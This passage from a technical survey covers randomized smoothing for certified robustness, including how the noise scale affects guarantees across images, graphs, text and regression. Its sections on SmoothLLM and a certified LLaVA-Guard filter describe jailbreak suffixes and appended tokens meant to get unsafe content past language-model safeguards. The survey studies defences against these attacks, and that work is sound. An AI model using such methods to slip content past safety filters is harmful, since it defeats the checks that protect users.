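An unbounded region may survive at every scale, but it can still shrink. If a cone's sides make an angle θ with its axis, its radius at distance a from the tip is a·tan θ, while the sideways noise has length about σ√d. Points on the axis therefore lose their majority if they are closer to the tip than about σ√d/tan θ. For θ = 45° in 3,072 dimensions, the tip recedes by about 55σ, or 14 at σ = 0.25. Doubling σ doubles this distance, because a cone has the same shape at every magnification.

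For two classes, Mohapatra and colleagues prove that a large enough σ shrinks any decision region that fits in a cone narrower than a half-space. With more classes, their proof applies only to narrower cones, whose sides must be less than 83.2° from the axis for CIFAR-10 and 75.2° for ImageNet.

### The measured turn in average radius

Mohapatra and colleagues trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers at seven scales, using the same σ in training and prediction. They measured the average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero.

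| σ | ACR | Mean radius of correct images | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 9.8% | 61.2% |
| 2.0 | 0.38 | 1.40 | 5.4% | 53.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

Mohapatra and colleagues find that the average certified radius (ACR) peaks between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. The ACR values at these two scales differ by less than their standard deviation (up to 0.03), so the exact position of the peak is uncertain, but the ACR is clearly lower at σ = 1.5. As σ increases, the images that are still classified correctly have larger radii, but there are fewer of them. Dividing the ACR by the mean radius of the correct images gives an overall accuracy of 82% at σ = 0.12, 47% at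 σ = 1.0 and 18% at σ = 3.0.

The limit that sampling puts on the radius probably accounts for part of the rise. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, the largest possible radius at σ = 0.12 is 0.46, and the correctly classified images already average 0.34. Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the later fall to vanishing class regions. Accuracy does fall as they expect, but the model at each scale was also trained with a different level of noise, so we can't use these numbers to separate the effect of smoothing from that of training.

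### Which classes lose most

Raising σ from 0.12 to 1.0 reduces accuracy more on the worst class than on the best. Mohapatra and colleagues report that accuracy on cats, the worst class at both scales, fell from 67% to 22%. Accuracy on the best class fell from 92% (automobiles) to 68% (ships). A defender who looks only at the overall accuracy of 47% at σ = 1.0 would not notice that the classifier misclassifies or abstains on almost four in five cats.

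Súkeník and colleagues found a similar trend over eight runs. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy across classes rose from 7.6 percentage points at σ = 0.12 to 12.2 at σ = 0.5. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it stayed below one point, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the data.

Much of the lost accuracy consists of abstentions. When σ rose from 0.12 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10, abstentions rose from 4% to 29%, and wrong answers only from 15% to 24%. Súkeník and colleagues suggest estimating the runner-up class's share separately or drawing more samples for the prediction. Either change would turn some abstentions into answers.

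The imbalance is far worse if the base classifier has never trained on noisy images. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed such a network for CIFAR-10. Its accuracy without noise ranged from 78% on the worst class to 96% on the best. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was zero on more than three quarters of the classes and 98% on the best one, evidently because the network gave most noisy images the same label. On ImageNet at the same scale, accuracy was also zero on at least three quarters of the classes.

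Training with noise reduces the imbalance because it tends to enlarge compact classes, while smoothing at prediction shrinks them. But the two effects don't cancel exactly, and too much training noise can make the classifier assign a compact class's label to nearby points from other classes. Suppose half of the data are in class A, all at 0 on a line, and the other half are in class B, with 40% of the data at −0.01 and 10% at 0.99. With training noise of 0.5, the points at 0 and −0.01 blur together. Class A has more data there, so the classifier returns A at both points and gets 80% of class B wrong. Mohapatra and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

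They also tried to improve training with several noisy copies of each image at a time. At σ = 1.0, accuracy on the worst class rose from 22% with one copy to 28% with 10, but fell to 3% with 50. They see this as a fundamental problem with noisy training. However, using more copies only makes the estimate of the same training objective more precise, so the drop may have more to do with how those networks were trained.

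### A classifier that is too stable

Large guarantees can also be wrong around images that the classifier labels correctly. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance-based adversarial examples, in which an attacker changes an image slightly so that its true label changes but the classifier's prediction stays the same.

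Every image x lies some distance ε*(x) from the nearest image that people would place in another class. If the certified radius at x is larger than ε*(x), the classifier must give that other image the wrong label. The certificate at x still counts as a success in certified accuracy, because the test set contains x but usually not the other image.

ℓ2 distance is a poor measure of how different two images look. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which a change of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A classifier that labels the original photograph correctly and ignores every change of this length must therefore label the pineapple a goldfinch. A better distance would always place images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. They prove that constructing one is as hard as solving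 the classification task, because it would allow a new image to be labelled correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

Their experiment used MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the most similar training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used the difference between the two to alter the digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When the program was set to change as few pixels as possible, it succeeded on 55% of the digits, changing 26 pixels on average. When it could change every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, it succeeded on 37%, and the researcher succeeded on 88%.

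Tramèr and colleagues tested these digits on a classifier with a proven accuracy of at least 87% under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 digits, it returned the original label 96% of the time, as expected from its guarantee, but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. Undefended networks agreed with people more often than the robust ones did. On the program's successful attacks at 0.4 per pixel, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% for one of the robust models.

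Such a classifier can still score well because the dataset contains few images between classes. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so a crude feature such as the number of bright pixels can help identify an 8 even though it doesn't define one. Training on rotated and shifted digits brought the robust models closer to the human labels, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

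None of the models in the paper was a smoothed classifier, and the attacks limited the number of changed pixels or the change per pixel, not ℓ2 distance. Still, the sizes of the changes give a rough idea of when smoothing could run into the same problem. A change of 26 pixels from black to white has an ℓ2 length of 5.1. For CIFAR-10, the paper cites evidence that changes of 25 brightness levels out of 255 can reliably mislead people, which corresponds to an ℓ2 length of at most 5.4. With 100,000 copies, a defender could certify radii this large only at scales above about 1.3 or 1.4. Certificates at σ = 1.0 and below don't reach these particular changes, although a much smaller change may be enough to change the label when it depends on a small object.

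### Do image classes have these shapes?

The vanishing theorem applies only to a class region that fits inside a ball. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all possible images lie in a ball of radius √d/2, which is 27.7 for CIFAR-10. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that a class whose region lies within this ball cannot be certified above σ = 0.707. The exact limit is lower, about 0.5.

Their measurements show that trained networks don't confine classes to this ball. At σ = 1.0, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 55, so practically all noisy copies lie outside the ball. Yet the smoothed classifier is right on 47% of images overall and on at least a fifth of the images in every class. The base classifier must therefore assign the right class to many points that are not possible images.

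A more realistic region is narrow in some directions and very long in the rest. If only k directions affect the answer and the region is a ball of radius ρ in those, the centre loses its majority when σ reaches about ρ/√k instead of ρ/√d. With ρ = 10 and k = 100, the limit is σ = 1.0 instead of 0.18. Training on noisy images can teach a network to ignore most directions, which may be why real classes keep their majority at much larger scales than the ball example suggests.

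It is also uncertain whether the shape of the regions explains the difference between cats and ships. According to Súkeník and colleagues, Mohapatra and colleagues hold that cats lie more in compact, convex regions, which shrink, and ships in regions that expand. But this explanation is inferred from the accuracies rather than from measurements of the regions. Noise may instead hide the fine details that distinguish cats from dogs, which would produce the same accuracies whatever the shape of the regions. One could test the explanation by fixing a network and measuring, for each class, how far one can move from the images in random directions before the network's answer changes.

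## What plays the part of the scale for other norms and other kinds of input?

An ℓ2 certificate protects against an attacker whose change to the input has limited Euclidean length. Attackers under other limits may alter every pixel slightly, repaint a few pixels, put a sticker on a road sign, add edges to a graph or append words to a prompt. Smoothing can handle each of these attacks with a suitable kind of random alteration, and each kind has a quantity, much like σ, that the defender must tune.

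### A limit on every pixel

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) calls this the most standard setting for adversarial examples and mentions 8 and 16 brightness levels out of 255 as typical values of ε. A change of at most ε in each of d coordinates has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R certifies an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d.

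On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.018, or about 4.6 brightness levels. On an ImageNet photograph with d = 150,528, it becomes 0.0026, or about 0.7 levels, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

Certifying 8 levels takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius can't exceed 3.81σ, so σ must be at least 0.46 for CIFAR-10 and 3.2 for ImageNet. Sun and colleagues certified at most 7% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of about 1.74. At σ = 3.2, the standard deviation of the noise in every colour value is more than three times the full brightness range.

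The same conversion works for the other ℓp norms, where the size of a change is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its coordinates' absolute values. For p above 2, dividing the ℓ2 radius by d^(1/2 − 1/p) gives the ℓp radius, and this divisor approaches √d as p grows. An ℓ2 certificate is also an ℓ1 certificate with the same radius, because the ℓ1 size of a change, the sum of its coordinates' absolute values, is never smaller than its ℓ2 size.

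### Noise made for ℓ1

When Cohen and colleagues proved the Gaussian certificate, they suspected that other noise distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms. For ℓ1 they were right. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, derived certificates for many distributions, and one of the simplest uses independent uniform noise between −λ and λ in every coordinate. A vote share of p then certifies the ℓ1 radius

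R = λ(2p − 1).

The noisy copies of x are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 2λ. Moving x by r along one axis shifts the cube, leaving a fraction r/(2λ) of the old cube outside the new one. An attacker can change at most that fraction of the votes, so a winning class with a share p of the votes keeps its majority while p − r/(2λ) is above one half. Spreading the same ℓ1 change over several axes never changes more votes than this bound allows.

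Here λ plays the part of σ, but the certified radius cannot exceed λ, even if every vote agrees and the defender draws unlimited samples. The noise has a standard deviation of λ/√3, so the limit is 1.73 standard deviations. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, σ, certifies a larger radius when the vote is lopsided (2.33σ against 1.70σ at a vote share of 0.99) and a smaller one when it is close (0.25σ against 0.35σ at 0.6). Uniform noise therefore suits a defender who adds a lot of noise and accepts narrow majorities.

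Yang and colleagues compared uniform noise with an earlier method that uses Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. On ImageNet, uniform noise certified 55% of images at ℓ1 radius 0.5 and 25% at radius 4.0, against 48% and 14% for Laplace noise. On CIFAR-10 at radius 3.5, uniform noise certified 22% and Laplace noise 4%. By the formula, radius 4.0 requires λ above 4, so a quarter of the ImageNet images kept the right label under noise with a standard deviation above 2.3.

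### Why larger p needs more noise in more dimensions

For p above 2, changing the noise distribution doesn't remove the dimension factor. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves that, for a large class of distributions with independent, identically distributed coordinates, the largest ℓp radius they can certify shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), up to a constant. Yang and colleagues reach the same rate for any distribution, even one that varies arbitrarily from input to input, as long as the certificate uses only vote shares.

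Blum and colleagues state the limit in terms of the noise itself. Suppose that a lead of more than δ in vote share must guarantee the answer against every ℓp change of size ε, whatever the base classifier. Then in at least 99% of the coordinates, the variance of the noise must grow at least in proportion to

ε² d^(1 − 2/p) (1 − δ)/δ².

For ℓ∞ the factor is d, so the standard deviation must grow with √d.

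The proof starts from the fact that moving the noise by an allowed change v can't alter the probability of any region by more than δ. If it could, a base classifier built on that region would break the guarantee. The corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε are ε√d from the centre in ℓ2 distance, and at least d/2 of them lie in directions at right angles to one another. The noise has to be wide enough to blur a shift of ε√d in each of these directions. Adding up the squared widths gives a total proportional to ε²d², or ε²d per coordinate. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the noise. Using a larger scale doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem already requires the scale to grow with d while the pixel values stay within a fixed range.

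The theorem's constants are loose. For changes of 8 levels on an ImageNet photograph and δ = 0.5, it requires noise of at least 0.61 per colour value (root mean square), but Gaussian noise would need σ = 18 for the same guarantee. Blum and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants. They conclude that dividing the Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d is almost optimal for ℓ∞. This is true of the growth with d, but in this example the Gaussian noise is still about 30 times the lower bound.

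These proofs also leave out what the coordinates represent. Doubling an image's resolution doubles √d, but averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels also doubles the ℓ2 radius, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Extra dimensions reduce the ℓ∞ radius only if the classifier can't average the extra noise away, for instance because it relies on fine detail. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that in practice certified ℓ2 radii are similar on datasets of small and large images, so the ℓ∞ radii are smaller for large images.

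### The √d in the ℓ2 bound

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, proved a dimension limit for ℓ2 as well. For any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin, the certified radius satisfies

r < (5/√d) L,

where L is the length that the noise stays below with probability p/(1 − 5×10⁻⁷). This seems to contradict the Gaussian certificate σΦ⁻¹(p), which doesn't contain d at all.

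The contradiction disappears for Gaussian noise because the noise has a typical length of σ√d, so L is also close to σ√d and the two factors of √d cancel. At a vote share of 0.999, the bound is 5.2σ on CIFAR-10 and 5.03σ on ImageNet, while the actual certified radius is 3.09σ on both. The radius shrinks as 1/√d only if the defender keeps the total length of the noise fixed, which leaves less noise per pixel as the image grows.

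*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the ℓ2 radius as falling at this rate. Its plot of the bound sets σ = 1/√d, which keeps the total length of the noise near 1 whatever the dimension. Smoothing doesn't behave this way on the usual datasets. At σ = 1.0, the denoised classifier of Sun and colleagues was more accurate on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so the larger images tolerated at least as much noise per pixel.

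Xia and colleagues propose splitting an image into two interleaved sub-images, smoothing each one separately and adding up the votes. (Sun and colleagues' method has the same name but is unrelated.) If p and q are the vote shares of the winning class on the two halves, the certified radius is

R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(q)).

With equal vote shares, this radius is √2 times the ordinary one. But each classifier receives only half the pixels, which should lower its vote share. For a flat boundary at distance t that depends equally on both halves, each share is Φ(t/(√2σ)), and the radius is t, exactly as in ordinary smoothing. A gain therefore depends on the two halves being largely redundant, as neighbouring pixels often are. Xia and colleagues report substantial improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For Gaussian noise, the bound still improves by a constant factor of about 1.4, which doesn't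 change how it grows with d.

### More information than one vote share

Li and colleagues try to get around the limits by collecting more information from a second set of copies, with noise drawn from a different distribution. In their main construction, this noise never exceeds a chosen length T. If the base classifier is right on all of those copies, its errors must lie further than T from x. This rules out worst-case classifiers with errors that close to x, so the certified radius grows.

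Their theorem assumes that the base classifier makes no mistakes on noise of length up to T, where T is large enough to include a fixed share of Gaussian noise. It also requires the original vote to use a particular generalised Gaussian noise, whose length varies much more than that of ordinary Gaussian noise. For large enough d, the certified ℓ2 radius is then at least 0.02σ√d. This bound is 7.8σ for d = 150,528, twice what 100,000 unanimous votes can certify with Gaussian noise, but only 1.1σ for d = 3,072. Dividing the bound by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which no longer shrinks as images grow.

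No finite sample can confirm that a network makes no mistakes in such a region. For the realistic case, Li and colleagues replace the assumption with what N unanimous samples can establish, and use numerical calculations instead of proving the rate. They find that the radius keeps growing with d with 200,000 to 800,000 samples. With the usual 100,000, it is still consistently larger than the ordinary certified radius.

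A new noise family without the second sample gains little in high dimensions. Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) derived the certified radius for one such family in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* and found that it converges to the ordinary Gaussian formula as the dimension d grows.

### Hiding most of the image

An attacker may be able to change only a few pixels, but change them completely. Changing a single pixel by the full brightness range in each of its three colours moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.7, which is more than most of the certified radii described so far. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed randomized ablation for this case. It keeps k randomly chosen pixels, replaces the rest with a special "missing" value, and takes a vote over the base classifier's predictions on many such copies.

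If the attacker alters r of the d pixels, a copy that keeps none of them looks the same as before. The probability of that is

s = C(d − r, k)/C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The attacker can influence at most a share 1 − s of the votes, so the answer is certain if p is above 1/2 + (1 − s). For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, this gives the following numbers of altered pixels.

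| Pixels kept (of 1,024) | Certified with a unanimous vote | Certified with a vote share of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27 | 20 |
| 100 | 6 | 4 |
| 400 | 1 | 1 |
| 512 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering k, the number of pixels kept, works like raising σ. It makes a larger guarantee possible, but the classifier has to recognise the object from less of the image. With half the pixels kept, even a unanimous vote certifies nothing, because any given pixel appears in half the copies. Taking more than 100,000 samples hardly helps, since that many can already certify a vote share of 0.9999.

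Against a sticker, a defender can do better by keeping pixels that lie together. Levine and Feizi also proposed showing the classifier one square block at a time and hiding everything else. An attacker's patch of m by m pixels touches at most (m + b − 1)² of the possible b by b blocks. Changing a vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two, so the winner is safe if it leads by more than

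2(m + b − 1)² votes.

A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 blocks of any given width if blocks wrap around the edges, and each gives one vote. Against a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, blocks of width 4 require a lead of more than 128 votes, and blocks of width 12 require more than 512. From width 19 upwards, the required lead exceeds the number of votes. A larger block shows the classifier more of the object but requires a larger lead. The defender can run all 1,024 blocks, so this method needs no random sampling and has no failure probability.

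### Flipping bits in a graph

A graph is a list of ones and zeros, one for each pair of nodes, depending on whether an edge connects them. A defender can smooth it by flipping every entry with probability β. If an attacker flips one entry, the probability of any noisy graph changes by a factor of at most (1 − β)/β, and the losing votes can grow by at most the same factor. The answer is therefore safe against r flips if

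(1 − p) × ((1 − β)/β)^r < 1/2.

With a vote share of 0.999, this certifies 2 flips at β = 0.1, 5 at β = 0.25 and 15 at β = 0.4. At β = 0.5, every graph turns into the same random graph, so the guarantee covers any change, but every graph gets the same answer.

Such values are too high for real graphs, because nearly all their entries are zeros. A graph with 3,000 nodes and 5,000 edges has about 4.5 million pairs of nodes. Flipping 1% of them would add about 45,000 false edges, nine times the number of real ones. In 2020, Aleksandar Bojchevski and colleagues therefore gave deletions and additions separate probabilities.

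Suppose the noise deletes each real edge with probability 0.4 and adds each missing one with probability 0.001, which still creates about 4,500 false edges. Each edge the attacker deletes can multiply the losing votes by at most 0.999/0.4, or about 2.5, while each edge the attacker adds can multiply them by up to 0.6/0.001, or 600. The kind of noise that the graph tolerates best therefore certifies six deletions but no additions at a vote share of 0.999.

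### Altering characters and words

SmoothLLM, a defence by Alexander Robey and colleagues, applies this idea to prompts that try to make a language model give harmful answers. Some of these attacks end in a string of odd characters found by optimisation, and changing a few of those characters often makes the attack fail. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes a randomly chosen share q of the characters in each, collects the model's responses and takes a majority vote on whether the attack worked.

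Its guarantee assumes that the attack fails once at least k characters of the attacker's string are changed. Suppose this string makes up half of a 200-character prompt, and k = 3. With q = 2%, each copy has four altered characters, and the probability that at least three fall in the string is 31%. A majority vote over 11 copies then stops the attack only 9% of the time. With q = 5%, the probability per copy rises to 95%, and the vote almost always stops the attack. A much larger q would also garble the user's own request.

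But the defender doesn't know k, and an attacker can look for a string that still works after more changes. So the guarantee depends on an assumption about the attack, while a Gaussian certificate holds for every change below its radius. Later certificates drop this assumption by computing the worst case over all prompts with up to d changed or added tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text). *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on such work and extends it to attacks on text and images together.

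### Text and images together

LLaVA-Guard is a model that classifies whether a text with an image is unsafe. To get unsafe content past the model, an attacker alters the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to r and appends up to d tokens to the text. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the image and replaces each appended token with a random one with probability β.

Separate certificates for the image and the text can't be combined into one that covers changes to both. A change to either one may reduce the vote share from 0.9 to 0.6, which leaves the majority in place, but changing both can overturn it.

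The joint certificate looks for the base classifier that would lose the most votes. That classifier flags exactly those noisy copies whose probability rises least, or falls most, when the attacker changes the input. For a noisy text z, let γ(z) be its probability after the attack divided by its probability before. One then finds the cutoff t at which the flagged copies have the observed vote share p:

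Σ_z P(z | original text) × Φ((r²/2 + σ²(log t − log γ(z)))/(σr)) = p.

The worst-case vote share after the attack is the same sum with P(z | attacked text) in place of P(z | original text), and with r/σ subtracted inside Φ. If the attack doesn't change the text, this gives the ordinary Gaussian certificate.

Delattre and colleagues measured the effect of β on image-text pairs that are unsafe only in combination, with σ = 1.0 for the image.

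| β | Examples certified | Mean number of appended tokens certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 2.29 |
| 0.25 | 71% | 3.07 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 4.00 |
| 1.0 | 41% | 8.00 |

More random replacement certifies longer additions, but on fewer examples. The unrounded percentages are all multiples of one seventeenth, so the sample may have been as small as 17. At β = 1, the noise erases whatever the attacker appended, so the guarantee should hold for any length. The mean of exactly 8 is probably the longest addition tested.

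The image noise also affects the text guarantee, because the image and text guarantees draw on the same votes. For three appended tokens and an image change of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38% at σ = 0.5 and 36% at σ = 1.0. With more than three tokens, certified accuracy at σ = 1.0 was almost zero.

These figures aren't comparable with those for majority votes. The filter labels an input "unsafe" when the share of unsafe votes exceeds 0.000046. With 10,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.01, four unsafe votes are enough. This low threshold adds 3.91σ to the image radius that a majority vote would give, which helps explain the average radius of 3.76 with one appended token. It also means that four false alarms among the 10,000 copies are enough to flag a harmless input.

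The results are weaker when the attacker may replace any token in the prompt. The joint method certified an average of 0.33 changed tokens, and text smoothing alone certified 1.02. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe. A larger guarantee would be wrong in such cases, as it would be for the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered.

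### Predicting a number

Some models return a number, such as the angle of a steering wheel or the edge of a box around a pedestrian, and a majority vote makes no sense for them. Median smoothing, which Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues used for object detection in 2020, returns the median of the outputs on noisy copies. For any value y, the share of outputs below y behaves like a vote share, so the Gaussian certificate limits how fast it can change. After a change of length r, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original outputs:

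from the Φ(−r/σ) quantile to the Φ(r/σ) quantile.

For a change of 0.5σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles, and for a change of σ, the 16th and 84th. For a change of fixed size, a larger σ brings the percentiles closer to the median but usually spreads out the outputs. When the output is a linear function of the input, the two effects cancel exactly, as they do for a flat boundary between classes.

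The mean is harder to certify than the median, because a few extreme outputs can move it arbitrarily far. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, deal with this by also measuring the variance C of the outputs under noise. The mean then moves by less than ε for any change shorter than

R = σ√(log(1 + ε²/C)).

If a model's output rises by 1 per unit of distance, its input can move by 1.0 before the output changes by more than ε = 1. The formula certifies a radius of only 0.42 at σ = 0.25, 0.83 at σ = 1 and 0.98 at σ = 4, so for this model a smaller σ lowers the certified radius even without sampling error. Other models' outputs may vary so much under heavy noise that C grows faster than σ² and cancels the gain from a larger σ.

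Zhang and Frank use the gradient of the smoothed output and known limits on the output's range to tighten the certificate. To test their method, they predicted how far handwritten digits had been rotated and compared the results with those of α-smoothing, an earlier method that averages outputs after discarding the extremes. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, α-smoothing certified nothing at σ = 0.5 or above, while the new method reached mean radii of 0.156 at σ = 0.5 and 0.210 at σ = 0.75. However, the new method's confidence intervals are only approximate for finite samples, and an attack at σ = 0.5 succeeded within the certified radius on 2 of 100 digits.

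### What carries over from Gaussian noise

All of these methods get their guarantee by making altered copies of the original input hard to tell apart from altered copies of the attacked one. If the copies are altered too little, they remain distinguishable, and a few changes to the input can decide the vote. Altering them more raises the possible guarantee but gives the base classifier worse copies to classify. The best setting therefore depends on how much alteration the classifier can tolerate, and no certificate formula includes that quantity.

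The trade-off varies considerably with the type of noise and input. With Gaussian noise, the number of samples limits the largest radius that can be certified. With uniform noise or hidden pixels, the formula for the radius sets the limit, so more samples soon stop helping. Smoothing over blocks of pixels needs no sampling. Graphs need different amounts of noise for additions and deletions.

If the defender knows which part of the input the attacker controls, the strongest alteration, erasing that part completely, can be a reasonable choice. A filter that replaces every appended token still receives the original prompt and image, whereas Gaussian noise of unlimited size destroys the whole image.

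## Can data determine one scale for a whole dataset?

A defender can measure how much noise a classifier tolerates by trying several scales on labelled images, but choosing among them is harder. Defenders use four rules: work back from the radius that has to be certified, search for the scale with the highest certified accuracy at that radius, maximise the average certified radius, or start from the distances between classes.

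### Working back from a target radius

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, solve the formula for the sampling ceiling for σ. With ℓ as the lower bound on the vote share when all n copies agree, a target radius r gives

σ = r/Φ⁻¹(ℓ).

For r = 1 and α = 0.001, the scale is 0.41 with 1,000 copies, 0.31 with 10,000, 0.26 with 100,000 and 0.23 with a million.

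No smaller scale can certify r with that many copies. But at this scale, an image reaches r only if the classifier gives every copy the same label. With 100,000 copies, a single different label reduces the radius from 1 to 0.98, and an image with a true vote share of 99.999% gets a unanimous vote only 37% of the time. A larger scale would require a smaller vote share, but the rule doesn't account for how fast noise lowers the shares, so it can't identify the best scale.

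Wong and Kolter's own experiment illustrates the difference. They wanted guarantees against fog, blur, pixelation and similar corruptions, so they trained a generator, a network that turns an image and a list of numbers (a latent vector) into a corrupted version of the image. The noise goes into the latent vector instead of the pixels, and the radii are distances between latent vectors. They picked three target radii, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the vector lengths that correspond to real corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, and computed a scale for each with 10,000 copies. The certified accuracies, in per cent, were:

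| σ | Computed for radius | At 2.7 | At 3.9 | At 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 2.7 | 34.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.22 | 3.9 | 66.1 | 15.3 | 0 |
| 3.19 | 10.2 | 86.7 | 39.4 | 0 |

At radius 2.7, the scale computed for that radius certifies about half as many images as the next larger scale. The same happens at 3.9, and at 10.2 the computed scale certifies no images. The 86.7% figure is doubtful because it equals the classifier's accuracy on clean images at that scale. Every correctly classified image would therefore need a vote share of at least 80%, yet more than half fall short of the 89% needed for radius 3.9. The other comparisons don't depend on this figure.

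Wong and Kolter suggest that the failure at 10.2 occurs because the noise vectors, with a length of about 23, come close to the limit of 28 that they set for the generator. The noise may be longer than 23, because they describe a latent vector of about 500 numbers. At σ = 3.19, noise in 500 dimensions has a length of about 71, well over the limit.

### Searching a grid

The obvious way to choose a scale from data is to certify a set of images at several scales and keep the scale with the highest certified accuracy at the target radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports the results needed to try this on CIFAR-10 with seven training methods. The table shows two of them: plain training on noisy images, and CAT-RS, which treats easy and hard images differently during training. The last column gives the average certified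 radius (ACR), and the other entries are certified accuracies in per cent, computed with 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

| Training | σ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.25 | 81.3 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.486 |
| Plain | 0.5 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0 | 0.562 |
| Plain | 1.0 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 0.534 |
| CAT-RS | 0.25 | 76.3 | 58.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 |
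| CAT-RS | 0.5 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0 | 0.757 |
| CAT-RS | 1.0 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 0.815 |

For radius 0.5, σ = 0.25 is best with both plain training and CAT-RS. For radius 1.5, the best of the three scales is 1.0 with plain training and 0.5 with CAT-RS. The images and the target radius are the same in both cases, so a defender has to search over training methods and scales together. Close to the sampling ceiling, the larger scale is better regardless of training method. At radius 1.75, which requires σ of at least 0.46, σ = 1.0 beats σ = 0.5 with all seven methods, by between 0.1 and 9.1 percentage points.

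The answer also depends on how many noisy copies of each input the defender can classify in deployment. With 100 copies and α = 0.01, the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.25 is 0.42, so this scale, the best in the table for radius 0.5, would certify nothing at that radius. Sun and colleagues suggest storing each image's vote share from a large run, because certified accuracy for any smaller number of copies can then be calculated. In their example, certifying radius 0.5 at σ = 1.0 with 100 copies requires a true vote share of about 0.81. Their training method reaches this share on 31.6% of images, compared with 36.5% certified using the full number of copies.

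They also recommend that researchers report, at each radius, the best certified accuracy over all scales. This compares training methods fairly, but the resulting curve combines results from several classifiers, and a defender can deploy only one. To choose one, the defender still has to decide which radius matters.

If the search uses accuracy under particular attacks instead of certified accuracy, attack size replaces the radius. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) tests smoothing on models that forecast where road users will move. The smallest σ gave the lowest forecasting error most often, with exceptions at an attack size of 0.25 metres in one set of results and 1 metre in another. For each of two forecasting models, one setting with σ = 0.25 metres improved on the unsmoothed model at every nonzero attack size on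 every dataset. A single scale can therefore be useful against a range of attacks without being the best for each. These results cover only the attacks tried and carry no guarantee.

### Maximising the average certified radius

A defender without a target radius may instead choose the scale with the highest ACR. Researchers have relied heavily on ACR. Sun and colleagues found ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that adapted the base classifier and claimed the best results for smoothing. Seven of them based that claim on ACR alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

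Suppose a classifier returns "cat" for every input. On a test set with ten equally common classes it is right on a tenth of the images, and its votes are always unanimous, so with 100,000 copies its ACR is

0.1 × 3.81σ = 0.38σ.

The constant classifier's score doubles whenever σ doubles, without limit. At σ = 3.0 it scores 1.14, while the best CIFAR-10 network in Sun and colleagues' comparison has an ACR of 0.844. Mohapatra and colleagues' networks scored 0.44 at σ = 1.5 and 0.32 at σ = 3.0, and the constant classifier would have scored higher at both scales.

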